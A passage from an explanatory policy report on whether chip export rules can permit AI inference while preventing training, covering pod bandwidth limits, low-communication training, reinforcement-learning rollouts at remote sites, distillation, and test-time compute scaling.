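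Training moved an average of 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while text inference needed about 10 KB. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB a second. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the models had loaded, although image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second.

They did not measure how much the limit slowed training. They write that a run could not finish in a reasonable time under it, and give a hundredfold slowdown as an example of what a sensible limit would achieve. Their traffic measurements give a rough idea of the effect, since a connection limited to 1 MB a second would take 2,000 to 3,000 times as long to carry the data that ordinary training sent.

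They also tested whether someone could hide training by using a method that communicates much less often. It cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected it easily because the remaining exchanges were much larger than any that inference produced. Making such a run impractical is harder than detecting it. A connection limited to 1 MB a second could carry 100 GB in about 28 hours, while the standard run's 10 TB would have taken about an hour and a half at the measured 2 GB a second with no limit. On these figures, the limit would slow the low-communication run about twentyfold, much less than a hundredfold. But the model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one would have more data to exchange.

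The limit did little to hinder inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install the monitoring in a few person-weeks. It records only the amount of traffic, not its content. Loading the weights is again the main inconvenience. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits is 140 GB and would take about 39 hours to load at the limit. They suggest allowing rare bursts or sending weights through a trusted server that checks them first. It helps that loading moves data in only one direction, whereas training sends it both ways.

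The prototype's main weakness is that the operator controls the servers running the monitoring software and could falsify its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivial to deceive. A company that wanted to show good faith could use it today, but an exporter that distrusted its customer would need tamper-resistant equipment or inspectors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to a separate prototype by Amodo that puts the limit in specialized network processors, a step towards enforcement that doesn't depend on the operator's own software.

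### Large models need large pods

Smaller pods are better at preventing training, but the best models are too big for very small pods. Llama 405B needs about 810 GB at 16 bits, while a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model needs 25 H100s just to hold its weights at that precision, and more to hold its users' conversations. Operators also spread a model over more chips than it needs, because this makes each answer faster or cheaper. The chips running a model have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so they need fast links too.

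A regulator would therefore have to draw the boundary around an entire rack or several racks. Inside that boundary, training and inference can use the same fast connections. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of peak performs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. It would need more than seven years to train the 100-billion-parameter example model and about 400 years to match Grok 4. But it could fine-tune the example model on a billion tokens of new text in a little over three hours.

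This is acceptable for a rule that forbids only frontier training, because customers can still adapt models to their own needs. But the margin shrinks with every generation of chips. If new chips are four times as fast, a pod of the same size can finish in two years a training run that used to take eight. The regulator could respond by allowing fewer chips per pod, but customers would be asking for more chips to run larger models.

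Faster inference also needs a higher limit on the pod's outside connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek's R1 could require about 1.4 MB a second, which is above the limit they tested and eleven times the one Scher and Thiergart proposed. Better text compression would reduce this, but a limit chosen for one generation of hardware may be too low for the next, and each increase also gives training more bandwidth.

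### Training with fewer exchanges

Network limits work because training normally requires chips to exchange data at every step. Researchers have been trying to remove that requirement because companies want to train one model across several data centers. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then send only the overall change in their weights, combine these changes into one update, and continue training from the result.

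If the sites exchange updates every hundred steps, they send about a hundredth as much data. In the original experiment, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with exchanges every 500 steps as with ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart describe a later test of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which performed slightly worse with exchanges every 125 steps and worse still with exchanges every 500. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since used the approach for models of up to 10 billion parameters, cutting communication by a factor of up to 500.

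Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this constraint by having a central program collect updates from whichever sites are ready, so a failure at one site does not stop the others. Their models performed similarly to conventionally trained ones at all three sizes compared: 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for the conventional version, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also let them combine different generations of chips and add spare ones during a run, which would be useful to anyone with scattered or mixed hardware.

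The largest of these tests used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one twenty-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow. This is a reason to expect the method to work at larger scales, but it doesn't show that the method works at the frontier.

The number of separate sites matters too. Their main experiments used eight copies of the model, and none used more than sixteen. A company that wanted to combine 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would need almost 800 copies. If each site were a whole data center, it would need only a few. The published results are therefore a much greater threat to a rule that limits connections between data centers than to one that divides each data center into small pods.

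Developers can also make each update smaller by sending it at lower precision. Reddy simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that 5 bits per weight, compared with the usual 16, were enough for a very small test model. One bit was too few when that model trained to completion. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated one bit early in training, but Reddy had no measurements from the late stages of training a language model, so the precision a large model requires is unknown.

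Together, these results give a rough test of the network limits. At 5 bits per weight, one update for a trillion-parameter model is 625 GB. A 10-gigabit connection sends it in a little over eight minutes. If sites exchange updates every hundred steps and each step takes ten seconds, they have almost 17 minutes between exchanges, so the transfer can finish while the chips keep working. The connection that made ordinary training 160 times slower would barely slow training done this way. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB a second, the same transfer takes about a week, and at Scher and Thiergart's limit it takes 58 days.

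*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that low-communication training undermines the basic premise of bandwidth limits, because it already achieves similar results with a hundredth of the bandwidth. This objection is strong against relying on the ordinary network connections between data centers, but weaker against a strict limit around each pod. For that limit, Scher and Thiergart's calculation started with a 1.5-million-fold gap and still left a 150-fold gap after much larger savings than DiLoCo's alone.

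A strict limit would also have to cover training methods that naturally send little data. Some forms of fine-tuning change only a small set of added weights, so the pods have much less to exchange. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts (rollouts), which widely separated chips can do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method and warn that a network limit may not stop these kinds of training.

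## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data: inference that feeds training

Reinforcement learning (RL) consists mostly of running the model, so a developer could do that part on chips exported for inference and update the weights elsewhere. The premise that running a model doesn't help anyone train one is therefore weakest for RL.

### One step of reinforcement learning

RL suits problems whose answers a program or a judge can score. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for R1, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. One round works as follows, with numbers from *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which used a version of GRPO on a model with 32 billion parameters.

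1. The model attempts each problem several times. In INTELLECT-2 it wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all. Generating these rollouts is inference.
2. A checker scores every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests, which takes only ordinary processors. If no program can judge the answer, another model does, and that is inference too.
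3. Software works out each attempt's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the average attempt at the same problem. This takes almost no computation.
4. The trainer runs the attempts through the model again, adds a backward pass and changes the weights. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. This is the only step that is training in the strict sense.
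5. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate, and they start on the next problems. This is a data transfer, neither training nor inference.

The formula in the third step is:

Advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem even though the chips have generated all eight answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour,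 Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of attempts with identical scores a degenerate group, and many of the 80 methods it compares try to avoid generating such groups.

### How much of the chip time is inference

At 2N FLOP for each generated token and 6N for each trained one, where N is the number of active parameters, generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. It takes a much larger share of chip time, because memory speed limits it. Suppose chips reach 8 percent of their peak speed when generating and 40 percent when training. The chip time for each token is then proportional to:

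- Generation: 2N ÷ 0.08 = 25N
- Training: 6N ÷ 0.40 = 15N

Generation takes 25 of every 40 parts of chip time, or about 62 percent. Suppose the trainer uses only a fifth of the attempts because the rest come from degenerate groups or fail another filter. Training then falls to 3N per generated token, and generation's share rises to 25 parts of 28, or about 89 percent.

Measurements mostly fall in or near this range. In a test reported in *TAILROLL* (2026), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 62 percent of each step (1,946 of 3,135 seconds). *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 percent for the same maximum length. For a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65 percent across four RL algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least half. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 percent on a workload with fairly short answers and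 58 percent with longer reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and, for very long outputs, more than 90 percent.

Some developers run generation and training on separate chips, so the split can be measured by counting the chips assigned to each. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL runs with two to three times as many chips for generation as for training, which means 67 to 75 percent of the chips were used for inference.

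Better engineering can lower generation's share of the training step. The scheduling method in *TAILROLL* cut generation time by a third, which brought generation down to 53 percent of the step. Harder problems raise that share because the model writes longer attempts and more of them fail. In INTELLECT-2, inference used about four and a half times as much computation as training, even when counted in FLOP. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow, and they give the filtering of attempts as a main reason.

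### Generating in one place and updating in another

In a synchronous system, generation and training take turns. Chips that finish early wait for the longest attempt, and then all the generating chips wait for the new weights. An asynchronous system keeps generating with slightly outdated weights while the trainer processes earlier attempts.

The trainer then learns from text that an older version of the model wrote. It can correct for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current version divided by its probability under the version that produced it. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stayed stable for 20,000 updates with this correction. The system could learn from attempts 64 versions old in tasks where the model used tools, and it completed training steps up to 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous system. The engineers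 first had to make the generating and training software compute the same probabilities from the same weights, because small numerical differences had made training unstable.

If generation can lag behind training, the two don't need to happen in the same building. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made this point in June 2025, when most of the evidence came from one experiment, INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, had just finished the experiment, in which a central cluster updated the weights while volunteers' computers around the world generated the attempts.

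Each new set of weights was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers, at about 590 megabits a second, which is slower than a good home fiber connection. After the transfer, the volunteers needed 22 to 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for a batch. The trainer took 21 or 22 minutes to process a batch, so the two sides' work overlapped and the trainer was rarely idle.

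The resulting model was only slightly better than Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It scored 78.8 against 76.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 67.8 against 66.1 on a programming test, but got about two points worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the logistics work over ordinary internet connections, but it leaves largely open how much capability such a run can add.

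Prime Intellect also had to guard against volunteers secretly substituting a model that needed less computing power. Each volunteer's software recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted machine could check up to a hundred times faster than the volunteer had generated the text. An exporter could use the same technique to confirm that a foreign site was running an approved model, but the check would not reveal whether the output went to a customer or was used to train a model.

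Later systems are larger or closer to commercial use. Prime Intellect again used asynchronous RL to train INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, on 512 Nvidia H200s. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test that divided the work much as an inference-only rule would. Sixteen chips in one data center trained a 9-billion-parameter model, and eight in another generated its attempts. All the chips were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H20, but those at the first site were optimized for training and those at the second for inference. Over 200-gigabit-per-second links, each inference chip at first waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. Better scheduling cut the wait to 2.5 seconds and limited it to two of the eight chips.

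Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, does this for a product. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built its Composer 2.5 model on the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, and improved it with further pre-training and RL. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes how Cursor spreads its RL over three or four clusters around the world. Fireworks supplies the inference, and the same service that answers customers also produces attempts for training. To keep each cluster within minutes of the latest version, Fireworks sends it only a compressed record of what has changed, about 98 percent smaller than the full weights. For a trillion-parameter model whose weights take up 2 TB, that record would be about 40 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second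 connection can carry in about half a minute.

The saving is so large because one RL update barely changes the stored model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99 percent of parameters stay exactly the same after an update, because most changes are too small to move a 16-bit number to the next value it can represent. With *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the trainer sends only the weights that changed, which cuts the transfer by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 after compression, with no loss of accuracy. Another approach trains only an adapter, a small add-on to the model. In *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, Dirhoussi (2026) describes a version in which the trainer and generators run on separate machines and exchange an adapter of a few megabytes through shared storage.

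These methods also weaken the strict limits on each pod's outside connection. At the 1 MB a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, INTELLECT-2's full weights would take 17 hours to arrive, or ten minutes after a hundredfold reduction. For a trillion-parameter model, the reduced transfer would be 20 GB and take about five and a half hours. If the trainer makes an update every half hour, the generators would be about 11 versions behind, well within the 64 that Shen and colleagues report. At the lower limit of 125 KB a second that Scher and Thiergart suggested, the same transfer would take about 44 hours and leave the generators almost 90 versions behind, beyond the published result. Both figures are optimistic, since more weights change between distant versions than between consecutive ones. The generators send their attempts back as text, which either limit has to let through for ordinary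 customers.

An operator could look for a few signs of this work. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollouts run on the same software that serves customers, but that the trainer also needs the probability of every token. Rollouts also involve many attempts at the same problem, although a customer who wants a better answer may ask for that too. Frequent weight updates are the clearest sign, because a company that serves customers can leave a model unchanged for weeks. Scher and Thiergart's idea of allowing fast loading only once every 48 hours would therefore hinder RL more than customer use. But these signs help only if the operator wants to find them, or if someone else can inspect the site.

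### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier training

This matters because RL is no longer a small last step. In mid-2025, Patel and AJ described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small next to pre-training. By December 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) concluded that RL used more compute than pre-training on balance. The table gives Lambert's figures for three models. Its last column uses the 62 to 89 percent range calculated above to estimate the share of each model's total chip time spent generating attempts.

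| Model | Pre-training (million GPU-hours) | RL (million GPU-hours) | RL's share of the total | Estimated share spent generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 5% | 3–4% |
| Reflection AI's Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 63% | about 40–57% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 80% | about 50–71% |

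Lambert estimated the pre-training figure for Inkling 2 Small, because Thinking Machines reported how long the run took but not how many chips it used. Lambert also warns that GPU-hours don't measure how hard the chips work. RL spends much of its time generating at low utilization, so its share of the FLOP is smaller than its share of the GPU-hours in the table.

Lambert cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, divide their combined compute. In that estimate, the share used for RL and other post-training rises from 5 percent at the start of 2024 to 55 percent at the end of 2026, while the share used for pre-training falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. The figures for later quarters are less certain.

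Chinese developers are doing the same. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes using RL to train the 3-trillion-parameter M4 model on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators. If the work was divided as in the calculation above, between 6,000 and 9,000 of them were running the model at any time. Those chips would be the easiest for a Chinese developer to replace with rented or imported inference hardware.

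A foreign site could thus do about half of the chip work behind a model like Beam without changing any weights. But RL improves an existing model, so an operator with only generating capacity would still need a base model and a trainer somewhere. Cursor's case shows that even a trillion-parameter base model may be free to download. Heavy RL doesn't guarantee a leading model either. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, by the companies' own scores, Beam trailed the best Chinese open models on a widely used test of command-line tasks.

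### Outputs kept as training data

RL trains a model on its own outputs within minutes or hours of generating them. Developers also keep outputs and train on them later, which places even fewer demands on the hardware. To make synthetic data, a developer has a model write problems, solutions or reasoning, discards what fails a check, and adds the rest to the training data. The generating site receives the weights once, needs no updates, and can send back the results at any time, even on a disk, so network limits would not prevent this.

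Somala used this point to argue for banning the H20, as did RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which compared the process to how the Go program AlphaGo learned by playing itself. Patel and AJ add that at least one laboratory was already generating training data on otherwise idle chips. A company has to own enough chips for its busiest hours, so it has spare ones at night. An American company's data center in the Gulf could answer customers during the day and generate training data at night, using the same chips and model.

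Even a small final data set can take a lot of work to produce. Patel and AJ note that one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers, but choosing questions of the right difficulty took repeated inference and a lot of filtering. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2, published in July 2025, is much larger, with four million reasoning traces that contributors generated together.

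An experiment from November 2026 suggests that such text can carry much of what a model learns through RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on small models and saved every attempt. They then trained the original model to imitate all the saved attempts, right and wrong, without using the scores. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the copy's improvement closely followed that of the RL-trained model over a thousand steps.

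The copy often needed only the end of the record. Training repeatedly on the last batch of 4,096 attempts, a thousandth of the total, brought it within one percentage point of the original on three sets of tests. On a set of logic puzzles, the untrained model trailed the original by 71.9 points and the copy by 0.9. An even smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get as close on school mathematics. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse, the copy's score on a mathematics test first rose from about 57 to 70 percent, then fell back as training reached the early, weaker attempts.

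Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of RL's compute goes into finding better ways of answering, and that learning from the answers afterwards takes little. If each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, the last batch is about 80 MB of text, which could leave a data center in 11 minutes even at 125 KB a second. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, and the tasks had answers that a program could check, so nobody knows yet how well this works at the frontier. They also found that one model's attempts can be used to train another, a process called distillation.

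Developers routinely distill their own models. Lambert describes one method, which DeepSeek used for V4. The developer first trains separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A single student model then generates its own attempts, and the developer uses the specialists' probabilities for each token to adjust the student. Running the specialists and generating the student's attempts are both inference.

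Distilling a competitor's model requires only an account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with all three companies. The figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

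Generating the text takes little computation. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters, 16 million exchanges would take 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do this in about a day, even at 8 percent of their peak speed. Training the 100-billion-parameter example model took almost 2,000 times as much computation. Restricting chips does little to prevent copying on this scale, because the customer uses the American company's chips and keeps the text. The company can only limit who gets an account and watch for suspicious patterns of use.

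Some developers do without distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion total parameters and 35 billion active, from scratch without other companies' model outputs, and it scored 97 percent on the 2025 AIME competition. But Microsoft has plenty of chips. A developer with few has more reason to distill, because the compute-intensive search for good answers has already happened on someone else's hardware.

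### Three ways to define training

A law that allows inference but forbids training has to define the boundary between them. It could forbid any update to a model's weights at the site, forbid any computation that contributes to a weight update anywhere, or limit the total FLOP that go into a model. The table applies each definition to the same activities.

| Activity at the foreign site | Weight updates on site | Computation feeding an update anywhere | Total FLOP behind one model |
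|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers, with the answers never reused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning an existing model on hospital records | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the original model's FLOP count |
| Generating attempts for a frontier model that a trainer elsewhere updates | Allowed | Forbidden | Counts towards the limit |
| Writing synthetic data for sale | Allowed | Forbidden if a buyer trains on it | Counts, if anyone can trace the buyer's model |
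| Pre-training a frontier model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on weight updates is the simplest to inspect, since it concerns only what happens in the building. But it would let most of RL's chip time move abroad. US officials might welcome that if an American developer had its trainer in Texas, because the foreign chips would be helping to train an American model. The same arrangement would defeat the purpose of the rule if the developer were Chinese and its trainer were in Shanghai.

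The same ban would also cover work that nobody is worried about. A cloud provider would have to stop selling fine-tuning, and it could not easily guarantee that its customers had stopped doing it, because customers who rent whole chips run their own software and a small fine-tuning job may last only a few hours. The ban would also affect sites that receive model updates in compressed form. Cursor's clusters, for example, add the changes to their own copy of the weights. Read literally, the ban would forbid this but let them download the complete new model.

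The second definition covers rollouts and synthetic data, but it requires operators to predict how outputs will be used. Under a strict reading, almost no operator could honestly certify that it complied. A provider can promise not to train on its customers' conversations, but it cannot know whether a customer will save the answers and train on them later. A chatbot's text may also end up on a public website, where another developer collects it for pre-training. Even routine testing influences later updates, because developers use the results to decide what to train next.

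Lawmakers could narrow this definition to outputs generated to train a frontier model. An honest developer could comply, since it knows what its rollouts are for. But a data-center owner would have to take the developer's word for it, the same weakness McGuire found in the certificates that Chinese buyers of the H200 must provide.

A limit on total FLOP best fits the proposal's purpose because it does not restrict small models or ordinary customization. The first problem is that it undercounts generation. Ten thousand H100s generating rollouts for 30 days at 8 percent of peak perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips training at 40 percent would perform about 10²⁵. A site could therefore generate rollouts for a frontier model for five months before reaching the total that a training cluster of the same size reaches in one month.

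Each operator also sees only the work done at its own site, so if a developer spreads generation over four countries, only the developer can calculate and report the total. Even the developer may find it hard to decide when one model ends and the next begins. Patel and AJ point out that RL can continue after a model's release, so a developer can keep improving the same weights for years. If each version's total includes the FLOP used for earlier versions, a model that started well below the limit will eventually cross it, perhaps during a minor update.

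A training limit is even harder to apply to models that start from someone else's weights. If the FLOP used to train the original model count toward the limit, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model is over it before it begins, and may have no way of knowing, since many developers don't publish their training compute. If they don't count, a company can take the best open model, add a modest amount of RL and remain far below the limit. Distillation raises the same problem. The last batch in Sheng and colleagues' experiment took very little compute to train on, but it carried the gains of a thousand RL steps.

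A more practical rule could combine parts of these definitions, allowing each site enough weight updating for customization but requiring a separate license for any site that regularly receives new weights from a trainer elsewhere. Inspectors could check both conditions on site without tracing what happened to the outputs, and Washington could grant the license to American developers and refuse it to Chinese ones. The rule would still miss synthetic data and distillation, because a site needs nothing more for them than it needs to serve customers.

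## Test-time compute: capability produced when the model is used

Reinforcement learning uses inference to improve a model's weights, but more inference can also improve a model's answers without changing them. If enough extra inference could make up for a smaller training run, a foreign site could reach frontier performance without breaking an inference-only rule.

### Spending more on one answer

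The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Each token of reasoning becomes input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results and correct mistakes. Generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about fifty times as much computation as a 1,000-token answer.

A user can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

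1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred tries, but someone still has to find the correct answers among roughly 95 wrong ones. Proof-checking software can do this in mathematics, and tests can do it for many computer programs. Without a check, the user can only pick an answer at random, which has the same 5 percent chance of being right as a single try.

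An unreliable checker also limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If 5 percent of the model's answers are correct, almost half of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

Where no checker exists, software can take the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among 25 independent attempts is right about 85 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 15 percent. Voting doesn't work for an essay or a research plan, because no two attempts are the same.

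Attempts by one model are not really independent either, because they share its blind spots. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set on 10 percent of attempts and never solves any in the other half. Its average success rate is 5 percent, so the formula would predict that fifty attempts at each problem solve 92 percent of the set, but they would actually solve about half.

Developers combine these methods in teams of agents. One copy of a model divides up a job, other copies work on the parts, and others check the results. Twenty agents that each write a million tokens use 20,000 times as much computation as one 1,000-token answer. The limits of checking also apply here, since an undetected mistake in one part may carry into the rest.

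### How far a fixed model can go

OpenAI drew wide attention to test-time compute in September 2024 with its reasoning model o1. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reproduces the chart from the announcement, which plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute it used for each question. The compute axis was logarithmic and accuracy rose in roughly a straight line, so over the range that OpenAI tested:

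Accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. If b were 15, going from 45 to 75 percent would take a hundred times as much compute, and reaching 90 percent would take another tenfold increase. A second chart showed a similar pattern for the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI soon went much further along this curve. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the essay that Ord later revised into the report, says that o3 scored between 76 and 88 percent on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, while OpenAI's earlier o1-mini and o1-preview scored between 8 and 13 percent. At its highest setting, o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared the amount of text that such a model wrote for one task to the entire Encyclopedia Britannica.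 But o3's training was also different, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from inference.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero gives a cleaner measurement because its developer, DeepMind, tested the same network with and without extra computation. When the program searched through possible moves before playing, its estimated Elo rating was 5,185. Without search it was 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games. Go suits search unusually well because a program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly and the rules determine who has won.

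Extra computation helps much less with some tasks than with others. Ord expects the largest gains on problems whose answers a program can verify, as in some mathematics and programming, and on those that people solve by methodical reasoning or over a long time. A user might reasonably run 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a more intuitive question, where extra computation soon stops helping.

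Models may also differ in how well they use extra tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Two indexes that combine the results of many capability tests showed no matching acceleration. In December 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think that progress in using output tokens can raise test scores even when loss barely changes, and that OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens.

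Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll adds that, in Kaplan's account, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. This gives some support to the view that the ability to benefit from long reasoning comes largely from training. If so, a site with an older model could not get the same benefit from its chips as one with a model trained to reason at length.

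### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Many AI laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used 10²⁶, as does California's SB 53. Ord argues that these thresholds become less informative when a developer or customer can raise a model's performance after training.

The 2025 essay puts this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

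Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The studies Ord cites put the factor of 0.7 anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the model could match a training run of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord also warns that performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference, and that getting past that plateau takes substantial research.

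In February 2025 Ord thought test-time compute could make training thresholds unworkable for governing AI. By October Ord thought it would only complicate their use, because large models also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. The effect on an export rule depends largely on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to keep the US ahead, it helps that American developers can spend as much on inference as anyone else. That doesn't help if the purpose is to keep a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, out of reach, because a smaller model may reach the same level with enough inference.

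One fix Ord considers is to keep the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to classify models by capability, and its code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute, but Ord thinks SB 53 leaves no room for such a change. Such testing is practical when the developer cooperates, but an export agency would find it much harder to know how many tokens a foreign customer spends on each problem.

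Amplifying a model also reduces the number of tasks the same chips can complete. If every task takes a hundred times as much inference, they can complete only 1 percent as many. A site with 10,000 H100s running the 100-billion-parameter example model at 8 percent of the chips' peak speed could generate about 340 billion tokens a day, enough for 340 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. With 10,000 times as much computation per answer, it could produce only 34,000 answers a day.

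Ord concludes from this that stolen or openly published weights become somewhat less valuable, because anyone who wants to use them widely still has to pay for the inference. Access to chips for running a model becomes more important relative to access to its weights. An inference-only rule assumes nearly the opposite, since it treats inference capacity as safe to export. Ord also expects chip export controls to become less effective, because inference can run at many separate sites and more companies can supply it.

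Ord's forecast assumed that pre-training would stall or advance slowly, but OpenAI's loss data suggest that it has not. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the sudden improvement to OpenAI catching up all at once after failing to scale up pre-training for the previous two years. If so, large training runs never stopped being useful, and a site that can only run older weights will fall further behind each time a developer completes one. Ord also expected the gains from reinforcement learning to stay fairly small and cited Grok 4 as inconclusive support. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise.

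### Inference that builds the next model

In Ord's other scenario, a developer uses inference inside its own laboratory. Besides producing rollouts and synthetic data, the developer could repeat a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gives a model extra inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to answer equally well without it, then starts again with the new model.

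AlphaGo Zero did this with Go. The network began with random weights, and two copies played each other, searching through thousands of possible positions before each move. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network then guided a better search. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of training.

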